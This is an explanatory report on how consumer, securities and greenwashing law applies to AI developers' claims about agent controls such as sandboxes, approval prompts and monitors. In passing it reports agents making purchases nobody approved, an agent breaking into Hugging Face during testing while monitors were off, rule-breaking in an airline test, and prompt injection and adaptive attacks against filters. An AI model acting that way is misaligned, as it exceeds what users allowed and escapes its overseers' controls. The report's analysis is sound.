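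In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case against SolarWinds but let the fraud claims over its Security Statement go ahead. He treated the company's more general assurances, in press releases, blog posts and podcasts, as puffery. SolarWinds had written the Security Statement for customers, but the judge found that it was also part of the information available to investors. An AI developer's page on agent controls could therefore expose it to a securities claim as well as a consumer one, at least if the page makes specific statements.

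The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that the SEC's factual allegations were true, and no trial followed. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed a settlement in principle, but on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion" and says it "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". The law firm McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing does not address what had changed since July. Other judges can still follow Engelmayer's reasoning but don't have to, and developers have some reason to doubt that the SEC would bring such a case again.

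### AI washing and agent washing

The SEC has been more willing to act against "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI or what its AI can do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled charges that they had made false or misleading claims about their use of AI. They paid a total of $400,000, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had claimed that its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, although most orders still needed human help.

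In a newer case, the SEC sued two shell entities over a fake AI trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors, as Romero (2026) reported on 1 October in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*. Because the case concerns alleged theft through a fake product, it offers little guidance to a developer who describes a real product too favorably.

The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, but he did not name any companies. Private investors have moved faster than the SEC. *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (Randall, 2026) reports that securities class action filings of all kinds rose 30% in the first half of the year. Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto all overstated what their AI did, but none of their cases was about a safety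 control.

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton has extended the idea to agents. Its *Agent Washing* (2026) uses the term for calling ordinary automation "agentic" and for overstating how independently or reliably an agent works. The term also covers presenting agents as more controlled or predictable than they are, which includes overstating the protection that sandboxes and approval prompts provide. The firm advises companies not to imply more safety than their controls support.

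Debevoise argues that specific claims about agents carry more legal risk than general claims about AI. "Our AI assists with analysis" is too vague to test. If a company claims that its agent "handles onboarding", a regulator, customer or whistleblower can check this against what the agent does, how often it fails and how much human help it needs. "The agent asks before any payment" is even easier to test, since one unapproved payment disproves it.

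This prediction comes from lawyers who advise companies, and it is persuasive for claims whose failures customers can see, such as a purchase that nobody approved. Few customers could discover a gap in a sandbox or a monitor that was switched off, so someone would have to obtain the developer's records. A specific claim is also legally risky only if it is wrong. OpenAI's 92% confirmation rate for Operator was more specific than its promise that ChatGPT's agent would ask permission, but it was much safer legally because OpenAI had measured it.

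### California's two theories

The California Attorney General cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute on the cover of the complaint, but not SB 53, California's law on published safety frameworks. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be fraudulent under the law if it is likely to deceive the public. The allegation that OpenAI misled people about its sandboxes and monitoring falls under the ban on fraudulent practices.

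A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community, such as polluting a river. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. California could win on this theory even if everything OpenAI published was accurate, because the alleged wrong is the danger itself. A win on nuisance alone would therefore do little to clarify how developers must describe their controls.

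The deception theory is harder to apply here than in Zoom's case, because Zoom made false claims about the service its customers were using, while the assurances California attacks mostly concern how OpenAI tests models in its own laboratory. OpenAI could argue that people don't choose a ChatGPT subscription based on that testing. California could answer that customers do care whether a company can contain what it builds, and that OpenAI would not have advertised its precautions otherwise. In a passage the FTC quotes, the Supreme Court reasoned similarly that a business's willingness to advertise reflects a belief that consumers are interested.

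California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out, and it told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. But California alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, a little other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

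### Florida and the eight states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and accuses OpenAI of deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices. Florida's courts define a deceptive act in almost the same words as the FTC. The Act allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The state also wants the court to find that OpenAI created a public nuisance and breached its duty of care, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) by EPIC, a US privacy group.

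Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe to use, able to carry out complex tasks and adequately tested for safety. The testing claim is the closest to a claim about agent controls, since a court could compare it with OpenAI's records. Florida also objects to OpenAI's claim that safety is core to its mission. That claim will be harder to prove false, because a court could easily treat it as puffery unless Florida shows that it reinforced more specific promises.

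Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's July 2025 announcement of ChatGPT agent, including the suggestion that people use it to plan and book travel. The state uses the quotation to argue that OpenAI oversold what ChatGPT could do, but the complaint's list of allegedly deceptive messages does not mention approval prompts, sandboxes or monitoring.

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of breaking state consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned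 with human values.

These suits, too, are mostly about a chatbot. The states allege that ChatGPT flatters users, reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also raised the danger from agents, but a ruling on harmful conversations would not settle what a company promises when it says its agent "asks before acting".

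*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI cites parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to users' ages. "Industry-leading" is probably puffery, but anyone can check whether the parental controls exist and work.

The claims in all ten suits are still allegations, and California filed its suit less than three weeks ago. Any ruling the suits produce on the wording of safety claims would probably concern the general statement that ChatGPT is safe. Such a ruling would still help in judging claims about agents, because it would show how much a company can say about safety before a court stops treating it as puffery.

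### The EU and the UK

European law would treat the sandbox sentence in much the same way. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans false information, as well as factually correct information whose overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise make. It also covers misleading omissions, but allows obvious exaggeration. The UK replaced its version of these rules in April 2025 with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under that act, the Competition and Markets Authority can rule that a company has misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, which is partly why Zoom paid nothing. However, the directive and the UK act protect consumers, whereas the FTC also protects small businesses. A European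 firm that buys an agent because of a false sandbox claim would have to rely on narrower rules against misleading advertising to businesses, or on its contract with the developer.

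## How much evidence does a safety claim need?

In the United States, a company needs evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, before it publishes a factual claim about its product. A developer that advertises "the agent asks before any payment" without first checking that it does breaks this rule, even if the claim turns out to be true.

The FTC announced the rule in 1972, in a case against the drug maker Pfizer over advertising for a sunburn treatment. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law-review article on the decision, the agency warned that a claim without a "reasonable basis" would violate Section 5 even if it was true. The FTC (1984) later put the rule into a policy statement. BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* explains that the statement largely followed the Pfizer decision but added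 that the evidence must exist before the advertisement runs.

### The reasonable-basis rule

The FTC reasons that a seller who makes an objective claim implies having good grounds for it. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had no such grounds, so making it without evidence is deceptive in itself. Puffery needs no evidence because it makes no objective claim.

How much evidence is reasonable depends on six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

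- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of gathering the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The FTC gives no formula for weighing these factors. For "the agent asks before any payment", most of them are reasons to set a demanding standard. The claim is specific and absolute, the product can spend the buyer's money, and a customer may not get that money back. Evidence is also fairly cheap, because a developer can run thousands of dummy purchases automatically. At a dollar per run, 3,000 runs would cost $3,000. But a true claim helps buyers choose, which is a reason not to set the standard so high that careful developers can't meet it. Expert opinion is the hardest factor to apply, since the field is young. Claims about an agent that only sorts holiday photos would need less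 evidence than claims about one that can use a credit card.

A seller who cites evidence has to meet a higher standard. If an advertisement says "tests prove", the FTC expects the company to have at least the support it advertises. A company that claims "Independent tests show that our agent asks before 99% of payments" therefore needs independent tests with that result, and a good internal test would not be enough. An advertisement can also imply a level of support without stating it. If a company wrote "99.7%", for example, most readers would assume it had measured the figure.

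A developer needs evidence for what reasonable buyers infer from its claim as well as for what it wrote. The FTC accepts that companies rarely have evidence for meanings they did not intend, but it expects them to foresee reasonable interpretations.

A developer that advertises its approval step in March but first tests it in April breaks the law in March, even if the April result is perfect. The FTC may consider the April result when deciding whether to sue, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, and how broad an order it needs, but it won't let a company replace inadequate evidence with entirely new evidence. For example, OpenAI's August tests of its improved monitoring could not justify any claim it had advertised before July.

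### What the FTC demanded of four AI companies

The FTC has applied this rule to several AI products. All four companies below settled, so the third column gives the FTC's allegations.

| Company and product | Claim | Evidence, as the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects all weapons, ignores harmless items, cuts labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors | Scanners missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops and water bottles | No performance claims without reliable evidence; some schools could cancel their contracts |
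| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Among the most accurate on the market, zero gender or racial bias, photos and videos cannot fool it | Not among the hundred best algorithms in government tests; error rates differed by sex and race; too little evidence on photos and videos | No claims about effectiveness without competent testing, which the company must document |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | Over 98% accurate on all types of AI text | About 53% accurate on non-academic AI text | No claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence; notice to customers |
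| DoNotPay, "robot lawyer" | Substitutes for a human lawyer | The company never tested whether it matched one | $193,000; notice to subscribers; no such claims without evidence |

Evolv's case is the closest to agent controls, because its scanner is a safety control whose buyers can't easily measure how well it works. The FTC alleges that one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A model that reviews an agent's actions has the same trade-off. It could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands, so its catch rate means little unless the developer also measures how often it blocks harmless ones.

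Evolv also advertised a report by a sports-security centre as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings. An agent developer could face the same charge if it chose the attacks for an outside test, edited the results and called the test independent.

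On 5 December 2024, a federal court approved the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order allows Evolv to rely on tests, research or other expert evidence only if qualified people did the work objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

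IntelliVision's claim that photos and videos could not fool its software resembles a claim that hostile web pages cannot trick an agent, because both are absolute claims about resisting deliberate attack. The order described in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) requires the company to record its test methods, its results and any information that contradicts them, which makes it harder to run ten tests and report only the best result.

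Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, wrote in a separate statement that "bias" has several possible meanings. Because IntelliVision had not said which it intended, he argued, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. By the same logic, if a developer calls its agent "isolated" but doesn't say from what, it would need evidence that the agent is isolated from the internet, the user's other files and perhaps other agents.

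Workado's 98% accuracy claim failed because its model was trained to classify academic writing, but its customers mostly submitted marketing text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) requires evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The proposed order also requires Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. This would give buyers something to check, which most agent developers do not offer.

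In DoNotPay's case, an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC (2025) refused because it thought a requirement to have evidence before making claims adequately addressed what DoNotPay had done wrong. A developer must therefore have evidence for the claims it makes, but this duty does not oblige it to test an agent about which it has claimed nothing.

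### Whether the orders still stand

The FTC has since set aside one of its AI orders, a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In December 2025 it found that the facts alleged did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the complaint never alleged that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing. The FTC had objected to what customers might do with the tool, whereas in the other four cases it objected to what the companies had claimed.

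That difference makes the other orders safer, but the FTC could still change or cancel them. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation. In January 2026, the FTC's case pages for Workado and DoNotPay showed no reopening, and in May its list of AI cases showed none for Evolv or IntelliVision.

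The current FTC also says it will keep pursuing companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do. It approved the final Workado order in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan appeared. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) reports that a proposed policy statement cites the agency's earlier cases on AI performance claims. In March 2026 the FTC proposed an order to settle its case against Air AI over claims about earnings rather than safety.

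The FTC may soon apply the rule to agents. Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed an investigation in September. Curi (2026), citing an unnamed source in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages on 14 October. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials. It would need both to compare the companies' claims with the evidence they held. So far it has not accused either company of deception.

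### What a run of clean tests can support

If an agent asks for approval in all 300 of a developer's test purchases, and the tests are independent, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails to ask on no more than about 1% of purchases, but not that it always asks. If the agent fails to ask with probability p on each purchase, the chance that it asks all 300 times is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 4.9% when p is 1%, and smaller when p is higher. By convention, statisticians rule out failure rates that would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

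For n clean tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. This is roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. The last column below is based on the assumption that a developer's customers together make 10,000 purchases a day through the agent.

| Independent tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Unapproved purchases a day at that rate |
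|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be far below 1%, or even zero. But the tests can't distinguish a perfect agent from one that makes 100 unapproved purchases a day, so they support the wording "at least 99%" but not "any". One failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a developer would need about 4,700 tests if one failed, instead of 3,000 if none did.

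A published success rate also means little without the number of tests behind it. If an agent asked for confirmation at 23 of 25 risky steps, its score would be 92%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 99%. The same score from 1,000 steps would narrow that range to roughly 90–94%.

### When the arithmetic fails

These bounds assume that each test is a fresh, random draw from the situations the agent will meet in use. If the agent either always asks or never asks at a given shop, ten purchases at each of 30 shops count as 30 tests, not 300, and the bound is 9.5% rather than 1%.

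Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for cases that fail. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of hostile messages at random. Someone who tries 1,000 variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the filter keeps missing that message, the attacker can send it to every customer, and the failure rate against that attack will be close to 100%. The developer's 3,000 clean tests would still be accurate, but only for the attacks the developer had tried. A better test is to let skilled attackers study the control and adapt to it, then report how many attempts or hours they needed. The agent can also be the attacker, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

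Tests can also differ from ordinary use. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but its accuracy was about 53% on the kind of text its customers submitted. More tests on academic writing would not have revealed this. When reviewing approval prompts, Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so a ten-minute trial would make the prompts look more protective than they are over a working day.

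Finally, a test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and surrounding software that was tested. Rule-breaking in the Carnegie Mellon airline test fell sharply when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and another replacement could raise it again. After changing the model, instructions or software, a developer should rerun the tests or give the tested version and test date beside the old result. The Workado order's "timeliness" requirement supports this practice.

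### Which evidence suits which control

The arithmetic fits controls that fail some of the time, such as a reviewing model or an instruction, but it fits code-enforced controls poorly. If payment software refuses one unapproved card charge, it will normally refuse the next 3,000 identical ones, so repeating the test adds almost no evidence. The main risk is that the agent can spend money in a way the rule does not cover, such as through store credit. The developer therefore needs to list every route to a payment and test each one.

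| Kind of control | Suitable evidence | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Code-enforced | Configuration record for the current version; list of routes to the action; a test of each route | "Our software refuses card charges that you have not approved" |
| Model-judged | Miss rate and false alarm rate, with the number of tests, date and version | "In May, our reviewing model blocked 930 of 1,000 test attacks and 12 of 1,000 harmless actions" |
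| Instruction | The text of the instruction; measured rate of compliance | "We tell the agent to ask, and it did so in 92% of 1,000 tests" |
| Optional | Record of the default in each plan; log of how many customers use the setting | "You can turn on payment approval, which is off by default" |
| Planned | Dated internal decision and timetable | "We intend to add payment approval" |

Some products need more than one kind of evidence. A configuration record can show that an approval prompt appears before every payment, but only a test with planted bad requests can show whether people notice them. The claim "Our staff monitor the agent" needs a record of which sessions the monitoring covers and a log of how quickly staff act on alerts. The developer should keep that log where the agent can't alter it.

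A configuration record also goes out of date. Cursor changed its recommended default in May 2026 while parts of its documentation still described the old one. By June, a record from April would have been poor evidence for a claim about the default, even if it was good evidence when it was made.

### Claims about risks that nobody knows how to test

Developers can reasonably object that many agent risks have no accepted test. Hong and colleagues, for example, found no benchmark with general, checkable rules for general-purpose agents. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for competent and reliable evidence about AI performance are still developing. Yet the Evolv order accepts only evidence that the relevant profession considers reliable. That standard, if applied strictly to agents, could prevent developers from saying anything about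 their agents' most important risks.

Developers should narrow a safety claim until the available evidence supports it. "Hostile web pages cannot manipulate our agent" needs proof about every possible attack, which nobody has. A developer could instead write: "In August, outside testers spent 40 hours trying to make the agent send money through hostile web pages, and succeeded twice." That claim needs only an honest record of the exercise, and it is more informative to a buyer. The 1984 statement allows this approach, because expert opinion is one of six factors and the evidence required depends on the claim. Ferguson's argument about "bias" also implies that IntelliVision could have reduced the evidence it needed by saying what it meant by the word.

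Narrow claims can still mislead. A developer might publish the three tests its agent passed and leave out the seven it failed. A page of accurate small claims can also persuade a shopkeeper that the agent is safe in general, and the FTC would judge the page by that overall impression. So the developer has to state the main gaps next to the claim, including any serious risk it has not tested. If the claim is about whether an agent can break out of a sandbox, the developer may need to describe how the sandbox works, report any known escapes, and say that nobody has a reliable estimate of how often the sandbox will fail.

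## What do greenwashing cases teach about claims of current practice?

Greenwashing means making environmental claims that are false, vague or unsupported. In one common form, an investment fund advertises that it screens out certain companies, such as coal miners or casinos. This closely resembles a claim about an agent control because the screen, like a filter on an agent, runs where customers can't see it, may cover only part of the product, and can have exceptions that the sales page leaves out. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the country's financial markets, has won penalties in three court cases over screens that did less than the funds promised.

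### Three screens with gaps

The amounts below are in Australian dollars.

| Fund | What it told investors | What got past the screen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's Ethically Conscious bond fund, 2018–2021 | Researchers check securities against ethical criteria, and the fund excludes those that fail | Nobody checked about 74% of the fund by value; at least 23 securities from 12 issuers broke the criteria | $12.9 million |
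| Mercer's Sustainable Plus options, 2021–2023 | "These options will not invest in alcohol, gambling and carbon intensive fossil fuels" | About $8 million of $174 million, or 4.6%, in March 2023 | $11.3 million |
| Active Super, 2021–2023 | "No Way" to gambling; also no coal mining, oil tar sands or Russian investments | Stakes in companies such as SkyCity (casinos), Whitehaven Coal, Shell and Gazprom; ten of the forbidden holdings came through an index fund that made up about 0.07% of assets in mid-2023 | $10.5 million |

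Vanguard's fund followed an index, a list of bonds that the data company Bloomberg designed at Vanguard's request. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd* (2024) sets out three gaps in the screening. The screening generally covered only listed companies. Where several companies shared a stock exchange code, researchers checked only the one with the most debt and applied the result to the rest. From July 2020, the fossil fuel screen also ignored revenue from exploring for thermal coal or transporting it. An agent's filter can have similar gaps if it reads web pages but not email attachments, or if the developer tests one payment tool and assumes the others behave the same way.

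The 74% figure, which ASIC (2024) quotes from the judge, is the share of the fund that nobody checked against the ethical criteria, not the share that broke them. Many of the unchecked securities were probably government bonds, which a screen for companies doesn't cover. The two measures are easy to confuse. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2025), a barrister in a later case argued that 76% of Vanguard's investments were contrary to its claims. The same mistake is possible with agents. If a filter is off in 30% of sessions, that figure describes its coverage, and buyers need a separate figure for how many attacks succeed.

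A Federal Court of Australia judge agreed with Vanguard that its product documents and website promised to screen only securities from companies, not every security. A press release, a YouTube interview and a talk at an industry event made the claim without that limit. Even the narrower claim was false, because some companies were not screened either. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024), the judge imposed a penalty of $12.9 million instead of the $21.6 million ASIC wanted. The law firm Ashurst's *Federal Court approves ASIC's second civil penalty of $12.9 million for greenwashing* attributes part of the difference to a 25% discount for cooperation.

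Careful wording in an agent's manual will therefore do little to help a developer whose chief executive tells an interviewer that "the agent is protected". It may not help the buyer much either. An investor who read that Vanguard screened companies could easily have missed that most of the fund went unchecked. A developer who writes "our browser mode filters hostile web pages" should add that the other modes don't.

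The written rules of Mercer, a pension provider, contradicted its advertising. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* (2024), the rules allowed some investment in companies that earned less than a set share of revenue from an excluded industry, and left some types of investment unscreened. For thermal coal, the limit was 5%. Managers could also override the screen, and they did so for South32, a mining company above the limit, in April 2021, the month Mercer recorded its promotional video. In September 2022, a jump in the coal price pushed the mining group BHP over the limit, and Mercer's board let one fund keep the shares for up to 12 months.

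BHP accounted for at least 93% of Mercer's fossil fuel holdings. By March 2023, the alcohol and gambling holdings together came to only about $7,300. Mercer still admitted that its claims about these holdings were misleading, and the judge agreed because the claims were unqualified. An unapproved purchase of a few cents would likewise contradict the claim that "the agent asks before any payment".

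Mercer could have worked out what the options held from the regular reports it received, but it had no system for checking its claims against them. It had a checklist for marketing claims but didn't require anyone to use it. When Market Forces, an environmental campaign group, exposed the coal holdings in July 2022, Mercer quickly took the video off its own website but left it on YouTube for another six weeks. The fossil fuel claim stayed on one web page until about March 2023, after ASIC had sued. The judge called the conduct "at least reckless, if not deliberate". A developer whose claims are spread across sales pages, manuals and app stores could easily make the same mistake, as Cursor did with its default approval setting.

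### The defences that Active Super tried

LGSS, the trustee of Active Super, denied liability, so in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd* (2024) the Federal Court of Australia had to address defences that Vanguard and Mercer never put to a judge. Agent developers might try most of the same defences.

LGSS argued that a policy on its website, two clicks from any page, qualified its claims. The judge said that a consumer who reads "No Way" has no reason to look for exceptions unless a footnote, asterisk or similar marker points to them. Likewise, a developer can't assume that someone who reads "always asks for approval" will search the manual for modes that don't ask. LGSS also described its promise about gambling as a guiding principle, but the judge thought no reasonable person would read "not invest" or "eliminate" that way. A developer whose agent only tries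 to ask has to say so, as Google does with "aims to ask".

LGSS bought its data on companies from a supplier, MSCI. MSCI's 2020 report omitted PointsBet, a betting company, and its definition of gambling excluded selling lottery tickets. The judge held LGSS to the ordinary meaning of "gambling", which includes lotteries, and rejected the idea that it had promised only to do its best. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises "blocks all malicious websites" can't excuse missing one by saying it bought its list of sites from a reputable supplier.

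Some of the forbidden holdings were inside pooled funds that other firms managed. LGSS argued that consumers would distinguish these from shares it held itself, but the judge disagreed. The same issue arises when an agent hands a shopping task to a second agent, because a customer who has read "asks before any payment" is unlikely to care which agent spent the money.

LGSS also relied on a documented procedure, which it called an overlay, for cancelling out indirect holdings by borrowing and selling shares in the same companies. But it emerged during the hearing that LGSS had mostly not used it in the period at issue. The judge added that the explanation would have left consumers "scratching their heads" anyway. Similarly, OpenAI had reasoning monitors but was not running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

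ASIC did not win every point against Active Super. It had objected to the fund's shares in packaging companies that sold cartons to tobacco firms, but the court's final list of misleading claims does not include tobacco. ASIC (2024) also acknowledges that some of the fund's policy statements about Russia and oil tar sands were not misleading. A developer can likewise expect a court to ask what ordinary buyers would understand by "payment" or "isolated", and the court may read these words more narrowly than the regulator does.

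The judge imposed a penalty of $10.5 million, although LGSS had proposed a limit of about $2.5 million and ASIC accepted that investors seemed to have lost no money. The judge agreed with ASIC that the real harm was to investors' confidence in ethical funds generally. ASIC (2025) also quotes the criticism that LGSS had run "a host of contrived arguments". Overstated claims about AI agent controls could damage confidence in the same way, because buyers who discover that one developer's "sandbox" was only a sentence in a prompt may stop believing developers who have built real ones.

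### DWS and claims about how people work

The Australian cases concern what the funds held, while the case against DWS, a German asset manager, concerns what it said about how its staff worked. DWS told investors that its analysts followed a policy for weighing environmental and social factors in their research. The SEC found that its American subsidiary had failed to carry out parts of the policy and lacked adequate procedures to ensure that its public statements were accurate. In September 2023 the subsidiary paid $19 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

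Agent developers make many claims about current practice, such as "our staff review every alert" or "we test every release against attacks". A written procedure doesn't show that staff follow it. To support the claim about alerts, a developer could draw 200 alerts at random and count how many have a record of a person's decision. If only 150 do, the claim that staff review every alert is wrong.

In April 2025 prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS €25 million because it had claimed to be a leader in sustainability and called sustainability an integral part of its DNA, and these statements did not match what the company did. An American court might well have dismissed both phrases as puffery, as the judge did with SolarWinds' general assurances. DWS accepted the fine, so no trial tested the prosecutors' view. The case is still a warning to any developer who plans to write that safety is "in our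 DNA" and sell the product in Germany.

### Rules on how to word a claim

Courts and regulators decide greenwashing cases years after the advertisement appears, but companies can use drafting rules to learn in advance which wordings to avoid. In the United States, these rules are the Green Guides, in which the FTC explains how it applies its ban on deception to environmental marketing. The Guides are not binding law, so the FTC still has to prove deception in each case.

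The 2012 edition of the FTC's Green Guides advises companies not to make unqualified general claims such as "eco-friendly", because consumers take them to imply many specific benefits and hardly any seller can substantiate them all. It advises companies to name the particular benefit clearly and prominently instead. The Guides also tell sellers to say whether a claim covers the product, the packaging or only a part. For example, a "recyclable" label on a shower curtain's plastic package is deceptive if either the curtain or the package isn't recyclable.

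EU Directive 2024/825 is stricter. It adds several environmental practices to the blacklist in the EU's law on unfair commercial practices, which means that a regulator doesn't have to show that the wording was likely to mislead anyone. The directive required member states to apply the new rules from 27 September 2026. They ban:

- generic environmental claims, unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance
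- claims about a whole product or business that are true of only a part
- sustainability labels that neither a public authority nor a proper certification scheme stands behind

A claim counts as generic if the seller doesn't explain it clearly and prominently on the same medium. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging comes from renewable sources is not. An explanation elsewhere on the seller's website would not make up for a vague claim on the box, which is close to what the judge told LGSS about its policy two clicks away. A certification scheme must be open to all sellers on fair terms and have an independent body monitor compliance, so a company can't design its own green label and award it to itself.

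Neither set of rules covers claims about agent safety, but an equivalent rule for agents is easy to write.

| Rule | Environmental example | Agent claim with the same fault | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unexplained general claims | "Eco-friendly" | "A safe, secure agent" | "Our software blocks the agent from changing files outside the project folder" |
| No whole-product claim that fits only a part | "Made with recycled material", when only the packaging is | "Protected against prompt injection", when only browser mode has the filter | "In browser mode, a model checks web pages for hidden instructions. Scheduled tasks have no such filter." |
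| No uncertified labels | A green leaf of the seller's own design | A "Verified Safe Agent" badge from the developer itself | No badge; the test results, with the date and version |
| No inflated improvements (Green Guides) | "50% more recycled content", after a rise from 2% to 3% | "Blocks 50% more attacks", after a rise from 2% to 3% | "Blocked 30 of 1,000 test attacks, up from 20" |

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a developer's filter runs when the agent browses the web but not when it sorts the user's inbox. The claim "protected against prompt injection" would then be true only of browsing. Under an equivalent of the EU rule, the developer would be in breach as soon as it applied the claim to the whole agent, with no need to survey customers about what they understood. Even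 for browsing, "protected" would suggest complete protection, so the developer should give the share of test attacks that the filter missed.

The exception for excellent performance would be hard to copy for agents. A detergent seller can qualify for it with the EU Ecolabel, an official award with published criteria, but agents have no comparable award for safety. Until one existed, a strict equivalent of the EU rule would ban the phrase "safe agent" unless a prominent explanation accompanied it. That seems a small loss, because the phrase gives a buyer almost no information. The FTC's approach leaves more room for context, such as a joke or an obvious slogan, but each case takes longer. The EU ban on partial claims is the more useful model for agents, since a developer can check which modes have a filter before publishing anything.

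The European Commission's proposed Green Claims Directive, from March 2023, would also have required an independent verifier to check many environmental claims before publication. Negotiations broke down in June 2025 in a dispute over the burden on very small firms, after the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The 2024 directive has no general requirement for checks before publication, but it does require independent monitoring for labels and for some claims about the future, such as net-zero pledges.

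### Why agent failures are harder to count

The Mercer judgment gives the value of the excluded holdings on seven dates, to the cent, because a pension fund keeps records of what it owns. Outsiders could also see what Mercer held, because Australian law had just begun to require such funds to publish their holdings. Market Forces based its articles on Mercer's investments at the end of 2021.

A few claims about agents can be checked with a similar count. For example, a developer can match every card charge against the recorded approvals and find the purchases that nobody approved. But if a hostile web page causes an agent to paste a customer's address book into an online form, the log may show only that the agent filled in a form. The judge in Active Super's case remarked that a member would have had to be "pretty diligent" to discover the forbidden shares, but an equally diligent user of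 an agent may have nothing to examine.

Also, if a fund owns BHP shares for a year, an auditor who checks on any day of that year will find them. A sandbox, however, can work for a million sessions and fail in the next, so inspecting it on an ordinary day reveals little about how strong it is.

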